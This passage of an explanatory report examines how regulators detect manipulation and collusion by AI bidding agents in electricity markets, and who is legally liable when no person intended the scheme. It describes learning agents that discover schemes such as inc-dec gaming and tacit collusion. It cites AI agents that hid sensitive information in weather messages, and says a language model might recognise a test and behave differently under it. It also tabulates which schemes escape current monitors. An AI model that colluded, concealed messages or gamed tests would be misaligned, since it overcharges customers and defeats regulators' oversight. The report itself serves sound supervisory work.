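AEMC's staff describe a form of collusion that would be hard to notice in any one company's bids. Each generator withholds a tenth of the quantity in its first seven price bands. Suppose a generator with 1,000 MWh to sell and a cost of $40 per MWh does this when the price is $50. If its rivals don't follow and the price stays the same, its profit falls by $1,000. If they do follow and the price rises to $60, its profit goes from $10,000 to $18,000. The staff are particularly concerned about this strategy because each generator risks so little.

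An agent can also spread its gains over many locations. Suppose a trader's daily profit at one pricing point typically varies by about $1,000, and a scheme adds $500 at each of 40 points. The gain is too small to stand out at any single point, but it totals $20,000 a day. If profits at the 40 points vary independently, their total typically varies by only about $6,300, so the combined gain is easy to see. Prices at neighboring points tend to move together, which weakens the test in practice. FERC already receives the data needed to add up a company's profits this way. Haque (2026), in *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance*, reports that AI could help trading firms track abuse across instruments and venues.

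Adding up profits helps only if someone knows which profits are suspicious. FERC bases its screens partly on past manipulation, and the reactive-power scheme that Wolgast's agents discovered matches no past case. A monitor could instead look for anything unusual. Tiwari, Bell and colleagues tried this in *Detection of Potential Manipulations in Electricity Market using Machine Learning Approaches* (2022), using bids from June to December 2019 on Nord Pool, the Nordic power exchange.

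Tiwari and colleagues simplified each hour's supply curve to five straight lines and measured how much it had changed since the same hour a day earlier. Several algorithms then flagged the most unusual changes, with no examples of manipulation to learn from. Analysts at the national regulator checked whether plant outages, production plans or large block bids explained the alerts for one Norwegian price area. They judged about half the alerts worth investigating further.

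That is a good rate compared with FERC surveillance, where about one review in 190 leads to a referral, although "worth investigating" is a much lower standard than a referral. The study can't measure how many manipulations the method missed, because nobody knew how many there were. It also covered only the day-ahead market. The method compares each day with the one before, so it could easily miss an agent that raises its offers by $10 a day.

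Another method is to forecast the day-ahead price and look for large errors. *Machine Learning in Financial Market Surveillance*, a survey that includes a power-market example, found that combinations of regression trees do this well. But a model trained on a year of inflated prices will predict inflated prices, so this method is better at finding sudden jumps than lasting rises.

### Twenty owners, one bidder

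Market-share tests assume that separately owned plants compete. Suppose twenty firms each own 50 MWh of the 1,000 MWh of capacity at node 2, and all use the same bidding software. As before, demand there is 800 MWh and other sellers can send 500 MWh over the line.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. The RSI columns use the residual supply index described earlier.

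| Sellers counted by | Concentration at node 2 | RSI without the largest seller | RSI without the three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 500 | 1.81 | 1.69 |
| Software provider | 10,000 | 0.63 | Not needed |

Node 2 looks very competitive when capacity is counted by owner, and it passes even the three-pivotal-supplier test. But it has a local monopolist, whose capacity is indispensable, when capacity is counted by provider. Neither view is necessarily right. Firms may compete as hard as ever if the provider calculates each owner's bids separately, but many of the Australian batteries that Eschenbaum studied competed less, which a measure based on ownership would not detect.

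To measure concentration by provider, a monitor would need to know which provider bids for each plant and battery and when it started. Eschenbaum had to collect this by hand and couldn't identify every battery's provider. The monitor would also have to recalculate concentration for every interval, because the effect depended on a provider's share of the battery capacity offered close to the market price. A provider with a fifth of all installed capacity might have most of what is still available at 7 p.m.

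The monitor would also have to know how much of the bidding each provider controls, since providers' products differ. In the intervals that produced Eschenbaum's main result, the provider's capacity near the market price belonged to an average of 2.2 firms, so the market often lost, in effect, a single competitor. A high provider share should therefore prompt a closer look at the bids, but it can't prove anything by itself.

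### High prices with no agreement

The three collusion tests described earlier require taking over a seller's offers or retraining the agents, which an outside monitor can't do. If two plants have offered at $80 every evening for a year, their offers don't show how either would respond if the other undercut it.

AEMC's staff doubt that access to the algorithm would be enough, citing research by Courthoud showing that a regulator may not be able to tell from an algorithm's inputs whether it can learn to collude. They also repeat Courthoud's objection that no regulator can ask firms to reset their algorithms, since training takes time and money. But a regulator could retrain a copy and leave the live version running. A bigger obstacle is that the test also needs every important rival's algorithm, or a good model of it.

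A monitor that sees only bids can still learn from the agents' exploration, because an exploring agent sometimes undercuts its rivals at random and the monitor can see how they respond. Suppose an agent does this in 1 percent of five-minute intervals, or about three times a day, and a rival responds by lowering its offer by $3 on average, while its offers otherwise vary by about $10. The response would be two standard errors from zero after about 44 undercuts, which takes roughly 15 days. The method fails once the agents stop exploring, and even before then the monitor has to guess which offers were random.

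Eschenbaum's test doesn't depend on exploration, but it can't tell fear of retaliation from a shared objective or a bad forecast.

Some coordination leaves a pattern in the bids. According to Brown and colleagues, Alberta's market monitor alleged in 2013 that generators bid in ways that revealed their identities and signaled to their rivals. The province later restricted the information it published. *Information Transparency* (2023) gives the example of a firm that marks a high price with a unique pattern to announce that it will keep the price high. The paper also applies machine learning to Alberta's data to study whether rivals could recognize one another. A monitor could use similar methods to search for such signals.

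Language models could hide their signals better. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites an experiment in which AI agents that were told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in messages about the weather.

### Detectors trained on power-market data

Machine learning might recognize collusion if it had examples to learn from. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) calls it reasonable to assume that an auctioneer can obtain software that identifies colluding bidders. The evidence from power markets provides weaker support for that assumption because there are so few proven cases.

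Proz and Huber (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, used two cases from Italy. In the Campania region in 2010, three companies priced their four plants out of the day-ahead market on Sundays and holidays. The grid operator then had to start at least one of the plants in the balancing market, where prices were two and a half times as high, and the plants took turns supplying the power. The market operator suspected nothing because balancing power usually costs more. An anonymous tip exposed the cartel, and investigators found secret communications.

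The second case, in the Brindisi region in 2016, looks more like what software might do. The larger of two companies began withholding power from the day-ahead market on its own, and the other joined in without any known communication. The cost of balancing services rose by €320 million from the year before. The Italian authority didn't charge them with collusion.

Proz and Huber trained a detector that combines five algorithms on statistics such as the spread of offers and the gap between the two lowest. They added four signs of withholding in the day-ahead market, including the number of offers and the total quantity. The table shows the share of auctions that the detector correctly classified as collusive or competitive.

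| Auctions used | Offer prices only | Signs of withholding only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campania, cartel members only | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| Brindisi, the two companies only | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Both cases, all bidders in the zone | 99% | 87% | 98% |

These figures overstate how well the detector would do in practice. The Campania test had only 37 auctions, so each round of testing used about nine. Training and test auctions came from the same episodes, so the detector only had to recognize a cartel it had already seen. Proz and Huber warn that it may have learned the peculiarities of two cases.

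They also balanced the data so that half of the auctions were collusive. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98 percent of each kind of auction, and one auction in 1,000 is collusive. In 100,000 auctions, it would catch 98 of the 100 collusive ones and raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in twenty would be correct.

Simulation can supply more examples. Razmi and colleagues simulated every combination of collusion and competition on two standard test grids and reached 95 percent accuracy. In a companion paper, *A Machine Learning Approach for Collusion Detection in Electricity Markets* (2021), they calculated the equilibrium for each possible cartel among four firms and trained a detector on the results. *Reformulations of a Bilevel Model for Detection of Tacit Collusion* uses optimization instead of a trained detector to search for collusive outcomes, and it found the strong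 cases of collusion on a six-bus grid.

Many of the learning agents described earlier never reached an equilibrium, so a detector trained on calculated equilibria may not recognize them. A detector trained on human cartels may also miss software that colludes in a different way. Brown and colleagues discuss a study that trained detectors on bid-rigging in Switzerland or Japan and tested them on the other country. How well the detectors transferred depended on the algorithm. Researchers might get better examples from the learning agents themselves. They could train thousands of bidders in simulated markets, use forced price cuts to find out which ones collude, and train a detector on their bids. But firms could then use any published detector to train bidders that avoid it.

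### What a regulator can do with a program

An investigator can roughly test how trading software would have acted on the same day without the transmission rights, which isn't possible with a human trader. For example, the investigator could rerun the software of the Scottish battery that sells power whenever the lines to England are full, this time with a forecast of no congestion. If it still sells in the same hours, it was following the national price. If it sells at different times, the original sales were probably made to earn the payments for buying the power back. Ofgem's distinction between ordinary re-trading and manipulation depends on this kind of difference.

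This works only if the owner has kept the right version of the software, its inputs and settings, and any random numbers it used. A language model's output may also vary between runs, so an investigator would have to run it many times, which is possible only if the vendor still offers the same version.

If an agent's owner rewarded it for profits from transmission rights during training, it may have learned to place losing virtual bids even though the size of the holding isn't among its inputs. Setting the holding to zero would then not change its bids, so the investigator would need the training records to see what the agent was rewarded for.

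Australia's rules already require some of these records. According to AEMC's staff, companies must record the information behind a bidding decision, the basis for the strategy and who authorized its use. The staff found that Mosaic's files technically complied but were fairly simplistic and contained limited information. They had also heard that some bidding teams have no trader on duty overnight when they use an autobidder, which breaks the rules.

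A regulator can also test software before it reaches the market, and more thoroughly than any firm could screen a new human trader. In the two-node market, for example, the regulator could give the software a portfolio of transmission rights, allow virtual bids and see whether it places losing ones, then repeat the test without the rights. Similar tests could cover make-whole payments, redispatch and baselines.

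Passing a test would be reassuring only if the bidder could realistically have failed it. A learning bidder trained too briefly may miss a scheme during the test and find it later in the market. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* measures the gap between a learner's profit and the best possible profit in a market simple enough for the best profit to be calculated. A regulator could require a small gap there before trusting tests that find no scheme in other markets. Even then, a bidder that shows no scheme in 300 independent runs could still use one about 1 percent of the time. Software that keeps learning would need new tests after it went live, and a language model might recognize the test and avoid schemes it would otherwise use.

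### Proposals and regulators' own AI

AEMC's staff suggest that each bid should state whether the participant used AI or an automatic rebidder. This would let the AER compare the two groups. Adding the provider's name and the software version would take little extra effort and would also make it possible to measure concentration by provider.

The staff are more cautious about the legal scholar Chan's proposal that generators notify Australia's competition authority when they change their algorithms. A change is hard to define, particularly for software that learns, and firms might report far too much or too little. The staff also worry about the cost of monitoring, noting that the market received more than a million bids in October 2021. That volume is no longer much of an obstacle, given how much data FERC already screens, but interpreting the bids is harder.

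Their other main idea is to publish less data. Operators could delay the release of past bids, or show only the transmission limits that currently affect prices. The staff advise against publishing anything that reveals a competitor's ability to store energy. After Australia's market operator began publishing battery data in July 2025, bids from batteries with the same software became more alike, but batteries also responded better to scarcity. Hiding such data from competitors could therefore make the market less efficient. It would also make independent studies like Eschenbaum's harder, although regulators could keep full access. AEMC's staff end by recommending a working group with the competition authority and the AER.

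In Britain, Yu's review calls for clear governance as AI systems in the electricity network become more autonomous. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) likewise says that rapid advances have made governance and risk management more important. The CMA more specifically advises firms to check their pricing software's input data where necessary, and to test whether small changes in a language model's prompt change its behavior. It also suggests explicit instructions against collusion. Such an instruction raised prices in the experiment described earlier, so firms should test its effect before relying on it. The CMA's guidance doesn't require firms to test their software before using it.

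The CMA also offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, including algorithmic ones. Its leniency program now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. The Campania cartel came to light only because someone knew about it. If a program colludes by itself, no employee may know, so tips may become less common as software takes over.

Regulators are also adopting AI. The CMA uses machine learning and AI agents to search for cartels and says it is screening for algorithmic collusion. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports similar work at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures, including those on electricity. EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) reports that the CFTC also planned a public forum in October on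 autonomous trading agents and how to oversee them.

Britain's financial regulator is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while people still make the difficult judgments, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) describes agencies that use AI to monitor financial exposures and communications. For power markets, the most immediate benefit may be sorting alerts. An AI system could check FERC's alerts, many of which are innocent, against weather, outage and fuel data. With that work automated, staff could use more sensitive screens.

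### Scheme by scheme

The last column gives the confidence in each judgment. Confidence is lower where the judgment rests on reasoning alone or depends on how the software behaves.

| Scheme run by software | Main tool | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding far above cost by a pivotal plant | Automatic mitigation | Stopped before the price is set | High |
| Withholding just under a threshold | Automatic mitigation; search for offers bunched below the limit | Passes mitigation, but the pattern is visible later | High |
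| Make-whole bidding by one firm | Comparison with similar plants | Caught, probably within months | High |
| Make-whole bidding by many firms with the same software | Comparison with similar plants | Missed unless staff also compare with earlier years | Medium |
| Rebate trades | Search for offsetting trades | Caught | High |
| Virtual bids to raise transmission rights | Forfeiture rule; screens for linked positions | Often escapes the rule; caught by the screens if repeated | Medium |
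| Trades to move an index | Screens for linked positions | Caught if concentrated, missed if spread widely | Medium |
| Inc-dec gaming | Offers compared with costs; software run again without congestion | Visible at fuel-burning plants; unclear for batteries without access to the software | Medium |
| Inflated baselines | Comparison with similar customers | Caught at large sites; visible in homes only as a group | Medium |
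| False schedules or outage reports | Meter readings and plant records | Caught if someone checks the measurements | Medium |
| Restraint between owners who share a provider | Concentration by owner | Missed | High |
| Tacit collusion between separate agents | Price screens and trained detectors | High prices noticed, cause left open | Medium |
| A scheme nobody has documented | Search for unusual bids | Sudden changes noticed, gradual ones missed | Low |

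## Who is liable when no person intended the scheme

A market monitor that detects one of these schemes still has to show that somebody broke a rule. Legislators and regulators wrote most of the rules for human traders, whose emails and phone calls can show what they were trying to do. A learning agent leaves bids, profits and perhaps a training log, and the people at the company may not have known what it was doing. Liability then depends on whether the law requires intent, and the main laws differ on this.

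### What the laws require

FERC's anti-manipulation rule, which dates from 2006, has three elements:

1. A company or person uses a deceptive scheme, makes a materially false or misleading statement, or acts in a way that works as a fraud.
2. It does so intentionally or recklessly.
3. The conduct is connected with a sale of electricity or transmission that FERC regulates.

Negligence isn't enough for liability. FERC modeled the rule on US securities law, where recklessness usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading others so obvious that the person must have known about it.

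FERC's definition of fraud includes any action for the purpose of impairing a well-functioning market, even if it involves no lie. But US courts disagree about whether purpose alone can turn a genuine trade into manipulation. In two securities cases from 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that it can (*Markowski v. SEC*), while the appeals court in Philadelphia required something more, such as false information reaching the market (*GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*). The operator of software that makes genuine bids could benefit from either view, because there may be no human purpose to find under *Markowski*, and under *GFL* the bids are lawful whatever their purpose.

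A separate FERC rule doesn't require intent. Companies that sell at market prices must give grid operators and market monitors accurate information, and a false statement breaks the rule unless the company used due diligence to prevent it. So if a language model reports a breakdown that never happened, the plant's owner is liable unless the owner had taken proper precautions.

The EU's law on manipulation in wholesale energy markets, known as REMIT, depends much less on intent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1106* (2024) rewrote its main definition. An order or trade is now manipulation if it does any of the following, or is likely to:

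- It gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price.
- It secures a price at an artificial level.
- It uses a fictitious device or other deception that gives such signals.

None of these mentions intent. When the charge is an artificial price, the burden is on the trader to show that its reasons were legitimate and that the order followed accepted market practice. REMIT also bans attempts, but its definition of an attempt requires intention, so a regulator would find it hard to punish a learning agent's failed experiments as attempts.

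Criminal liability requires stricter proof. Britain kept REMIT when it left the EU. The British criminal offense, set out in Better Regulation's *Regulation 4 Offences of market manipulation in wholesale energy products*, requires that a person intended to give false signals or was reckless about giving them.

Australia's electricity rules prohibit false or misleading bids. However, AEMC's staff note that a generator may change its bid because of a subjective expectation, even one that is neither likely nor reasonable. It is unclear whose expectation counts when software submits the bid. If the software's forecast counts, the regulator may find it easier to establish than a human trader's expectation, because it can check a log of what the program predicted at the time.

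Competition law bans anti-competitive conduct between rivals only if they have had some contact. In Britain, according to the CMA, the ban applies only if there is an agreement or a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing. EU law has the same requirement, and the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, so none of the three covers tacit collusion.

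The table shows the likely position if nobody at the companies noticed what their software was doing.

| Law | One learner finds inc-dec gaming | Two learners keep prices high | Rivals' bids come from one provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's anti-manipulation rule | Hard to prove | Very hard to prove, since nobody deceives anyone | Very hard to prove |
| REMIT | Possible breach | Possible breach if the price is "artificial" | Possible breach if the price is "artificial" |
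| Australia's bidding rules | Breach unlikely | Breach unlikely | Breach unlikely |
| Competition law | Doesn't apply unless the firm is dominant | No breach without contact between the owners | Possible breach if the provider uses rivals' confidential data |

### Whose knowledge counts

A company's intent normally comes from its employees. A program isn't an employee or a legal person, so a court has to look for the relevant knowledge in the people who built or ran it, and may find that none of them had it.

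Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The court had to decide whether the seller had known the buyers were making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known while writing the program and up to the time of the trades. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, looked instead at what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

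That was a contract dispute about software that followed fixed instructions. A court applying the majority's approach to a reinforcement learner would often find no guilty knowledge, because the programmer wrote a learning rule and never saw the strategy. Mance's approach works better, because a reasonable trader who saw the old plant from the inc-dec example offering power at $10 when it cost $60 to produce would have wanted an explanation.

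A person can also learn of the scheme after it has started. Suppose the old plant's software starts inc-dec gaming on March 1 and makes $750 an hour for four hours a day. After 40 days it has made $120,000, and the daily reports show 8,000 MWh sold and none produced. If a manager reads those reports, understands them and leaves the software running, the manager has chosen to continue the scheme.

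Recklessness could cover the earlier period too, but only if the danger was obvious when the company switched the software on. That is easier to argue in a case against a large trading firm that rewarded its agent for redispatch profits after researchers had shown that such agents learn the scheme. By contrast, the owner of a single battery who bought a standard autobidder may never have heard of inc-dec gaming.

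A duty to supervise would cover more of the cases in which no person intended the scheme. The CFTC imposes one on the firms it registers and can penalize poor supervision without proving manipulation. FERC imposes no equally general duty, although a company's compliance program can affect the size of a penalty.

### One learner and a congested line

Under REMIT, a regulator could argue that the old plant's $10 offer gave a false signal about supply, because it suggested that 50 MWh of cheap power was available at node 1. The owner would reply that the offer was genuine and that the plant would have delivered if the line had spare capacity. REMIT's definition doesn't settle the matter, and ACER's guidance on applying it isn't binding.

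Regulators may consider purpose even where the definition doesn't mention it, as Ofgem does with re-trading. Rerunning the software without congestion in its forecast could show whether the forecast congestion led to the sales, but a court would still have to decide whether that counts as a purpose and, if so, whose.

FERC would have a harder case. It would need to show that the offer was deceptive and that a person was at least reckless. Its argument against JPMorgan, that the bids only appeared economic, could help it show deception. Recklessness would depend on what the owner knew or ignored.

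The classic version of the scheme is not possible in Australia's main power market, which settles energy in a single real-time market. In the closest equivalent, a plant behind a congested line offers power at the lowest allowed price so that the market operator chooses it over its neighbors. The plant's owner intends to deliver the power, so the bid isn't false.

A rule based on results avoids the question of intent. Britain's generation licenses, for example, forbid generators from profiting excessively from transmission congestion, whatever their intent. Such a rule suits learning software, but the regulator has to decide how much profit is excessive, and honest companies need to be able to predict where that limit will be.

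### Two learners and no agreement

Suppose the trading agents for two plants with costs of $40 have learned to offer at $80, and each would retaliate if the other undercut it. Their offers are open and genuine, so FERC's rule gives an investigator little basis for a case.

REMIT is more promising because its definition of manipulation covers an artificial price secured by "a person, or persons acting in collaboration". Two programs that have never communicated are hard to describe as collaborating, but a regulator could treat each owner as a person who secured the price. The regulator would then have to explain why the $80 price is artificial. If any price above cost were artificial, ordinary high prices during a shortage would be manipulation too.

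Once the regulator had shown that the price was artificial, each owner would have to show legitimate reasons for its offers. An owner who can't explain why its agent offers at $80 would be in a weak position. Saying that the offer maximizes profit wouldn't distinguish the owner from a manipulator, because honest sellers maximize profit too.

Competition law offers a remedy but probably no punishment. The CMA can open a market investigation and correct the effects of coordination without deciding whether the firms had an understanding or coordinated tacitly. It could, for example, restrict the data that sellers see. That fits a case in which customers overpaid but no person did anything wrong, though it wouldn't deter firms from using such software.

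In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington argues for banning certain kinds of pricing algorithms, so that a court would examine the program's strategy instead of looking for communication between firms. Deciding which algorithms to ban is difficult, because a program that lowers its offer after a rival does may be retaliating or just competing.

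### Rivals with the same provider

Competition law is more useful when a third party connects the rivals. The CMA warns that firms can break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, even if they never speak to each other. A firm may be liable if it could reasonably expect the software's advice to draw on a rival's confidential information, whether or not anyone has told it so. Fines can reach 10 percent of annual turnover.

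Providers can be liable too, such as when they give rivals pricing advice based on confidential information from each. For batteries, liability would depend largely on what data the software uses. If it uses only public prices and regional totals, its customers may bid alike without exchanging any information. If it uses the fact that one customer's battery is nearly empty to advise another to wait for a higher price, it has passed on a commercial secret. Eschenbaum's evidence from Australian batteries can't show which of these happened, if either did.

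The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar arrangement in *VM Remonts* (2016). The same consultant had prepared three companies' bids to supply food to schools and nurseries in Jūrmala, Latvia, and had used one bid to set the prices in the others. The court ruled that a company can be liable for an outside consultant's conduct if it controlled the consultant, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. The last condition could also apply to a battery owner who knows that its rivals use the same provider and never asks how the software treats them.

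The US Justice Department has treated a power seller's contract with a bank as an unlawful agreement, even though no rival was a party to it. In 2006 KeySpan, a large seller of generating capacity in New York City, signed a financial contract with Morgan Stanley that paid more when capacity prices rose. The bank had a matching contract with Astoria, one of KeySpan's rivals. In effect, KeySpan now profited from Astoria's sales as well as its own, and it kept its offers high. KeySpan settled the case for $12 million and Morgan Stanley for $4.8 million. Software that gives weight to other customers' profits creates a similar incentive, but KeySpan's managers chose their contract, whereas a battery's owner may not know what its software maximizes.

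US courts disagree about when a shared pricing program amounts to an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip didn't restrain trade just by licensing the same software. The hotels' customers had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. A federal court in Seattle was stricter in a 2024 case about apartment rents, allowing tenants to argue that landlords who used the same company's software had fixed prices.

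Manipulation law puts most of the responsibility on whoever trades. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* summarizes guidance from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. An investment firm is "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the algorithmic trading requirements, even when it uses someone else's algorithm. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that the firm must be able to suspend the software without the provider's consent. This guidance covers financial markets, but energy regulators could take the same approach.

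Holding owners responsible for a trading program gives them a reason to ask questions about it, but the provider often has the answers, and an owner may have no way to inspect the program. FERC's rule could apply to the provider itself, since it covers any entity that manipulates "directly or indirectly", and FERC has pursued an outside adviser before, in the Silkman case. FERC would still have to prove that the provider's own staff intended the scheme or were reckless.

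### The European duties since 2024

The 2024 amendments also created duties that apply before any manipulation occurs. Under Article 5a of REMIT, a firm that uses algorithmic trading must have effective controls, set trading limits, and test and monitor its systems. The controls must ensure that those systems comply with REMIT, including its ban on manipulation. The firm must notify its national regulator and ACER that it uses algorithmic trading, and keep records for five years. The regulator can require a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, controls and tests.

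The definition covers any algorithm that decides details of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, with little or no human involvement, whether or not the algorithm learns or uses AI. It therefore includes optimizers as well as reinforcement learners.

Article 5a comes closest to covering schemes that no person intended. If a battery's software finds inc-dec gaming and the owner never tested for it, a regulator may be able to penalize the owner for poor controls even if it can't prove manipulation. For manipulation, each country's maximum fine must be at least 15 percent of a company's annual turnover, which is €30 million for a company with a turnover of €200 million. The European Union set similar minimums for several other breaches but not for Article 5a, so each country decides how large the maximum fine for poor controls should be.

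Article 5a requires a firm to keep records good enough for a regulator to monitor compliance, but it doesn't specifically require the firm to keep old versions of a trained model or the rewards used in training, which an investigator may need.

Many firms don't seem to have complied with even the simplest duty, which is to declare that they use algorithmic trading. The requirement took effect on May 7, 2024, according to ACER's *Second open letter revised REMIT*. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) reports that almost two years later, only 671 of 21,169 registered market participants, about 3 percent, had made this declaration. Many registered firms rarely trade, but even if all 671 were among the 2,812 firms active on organized marketplaces in the first quarter of 2026, they would make up just 24 percent of that group. On EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, automated systems accounted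 for 70 percent of the traded volume in 2024, up from 44 percent in 2020.

Firms must declare software from outside vendors too, however simple it is. From October 29, 2027, transaction reports will also include a code for the algorithm behind each order. If firms that use the same vendor's program reported recognizably related codes, regulators could begin to measure concentration by vendor, but the current plans don't guarantee that.

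In the best-documented algorithmic cases so far, companies used software as a tool. In 2024 Spain's regulator penalized Neuro Energía, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia for using bots to flood the country's intraday market with orders, most of which it considered non-genuine. The firms meant to slow the exchange's computers so that their real offers would be first in the queue when more transmission capacity to France became available. The decisions were open to appeal. ACER describes this as a strategy the companies carried out with bots, not one the bots discovered, so it doesn't show who is liable when nobody planned the scheme.

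Regulators are paying more attention to manipulation by algorithm. It was a main topic when Europe's energy and financial regulators met in November 2025, according to ACER's *Algorithmic trading tops the agenda of the financial and energy regulators' forum* (2025). Bird & Bird's *Are you ready for REMIT II?* reports that the Dutch regulator has said it may fine firms that don't comply with the new duties. Agence Europe's *ACER unveils how it will conduct cross-border investigations* (2026) reports that ACER planned to begin these investigations in the second half of 2026, though national regulators would still set any fines.

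*AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* argues that the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, may be better than the existing rules on algorithmic trading. However, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers safety components in electricity supply and doesn't mention power trading, so its strictest duties wouldn't normally apply to a bidding agent.

### The United States and Britain

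No US power-market rule appears to address bidding algorithms directly. FERC's anti-manipulation rule and its rules of conduct for sellers don't mention them, although the grid operators' long rulebooks could contain a narrower provision. The CFTC requires futures exchanges to guard against disruption from electronic trading, but that requirement covers power futures, not the offers submitted to a grid operator for plants and batteries. FERC can still apply its general rules to software, but they don't require a firm to declare its algorithm, test it or keep its training records.

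Article 5a doesn't apply in Britain, which left the EU before the amendments. Ofgem is considering guidance instead. In June 2026, Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) asked for views on how energy companies can show that their AI systems, including those used for trading and pricing, work safely and fairly. "Assurance" means producing evidence that a system meets its requirements, through testing, monitoring, audits or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. Companies at an earlier workshop, described in Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), stressed that assurance has to cover a system's whole life.

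Ofgem's consultation, which closed on August 12, proposed no new legal requirements, and companies remain responsible for complying with the existing rules whatever software they use. Ofgem asked whether energy-specific guidance would help and which risks are hardest to link to real outcomes. Manipulation that a program discovers by itself would be a good example of such a risk, but the document doesn't discuss it.

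Even voluntary guidance could affect liability. If Ofgem recommended testing every bidding agent for inc-dec gaming, a company that skipped the test would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the scheme. In its response, the consultancy Oxera asks for continuous monitoring and tests with real-world data instead of one-off audits. It also wants Ofgem to clarify how responsibility is divided between energy companies and their AI suppliers.
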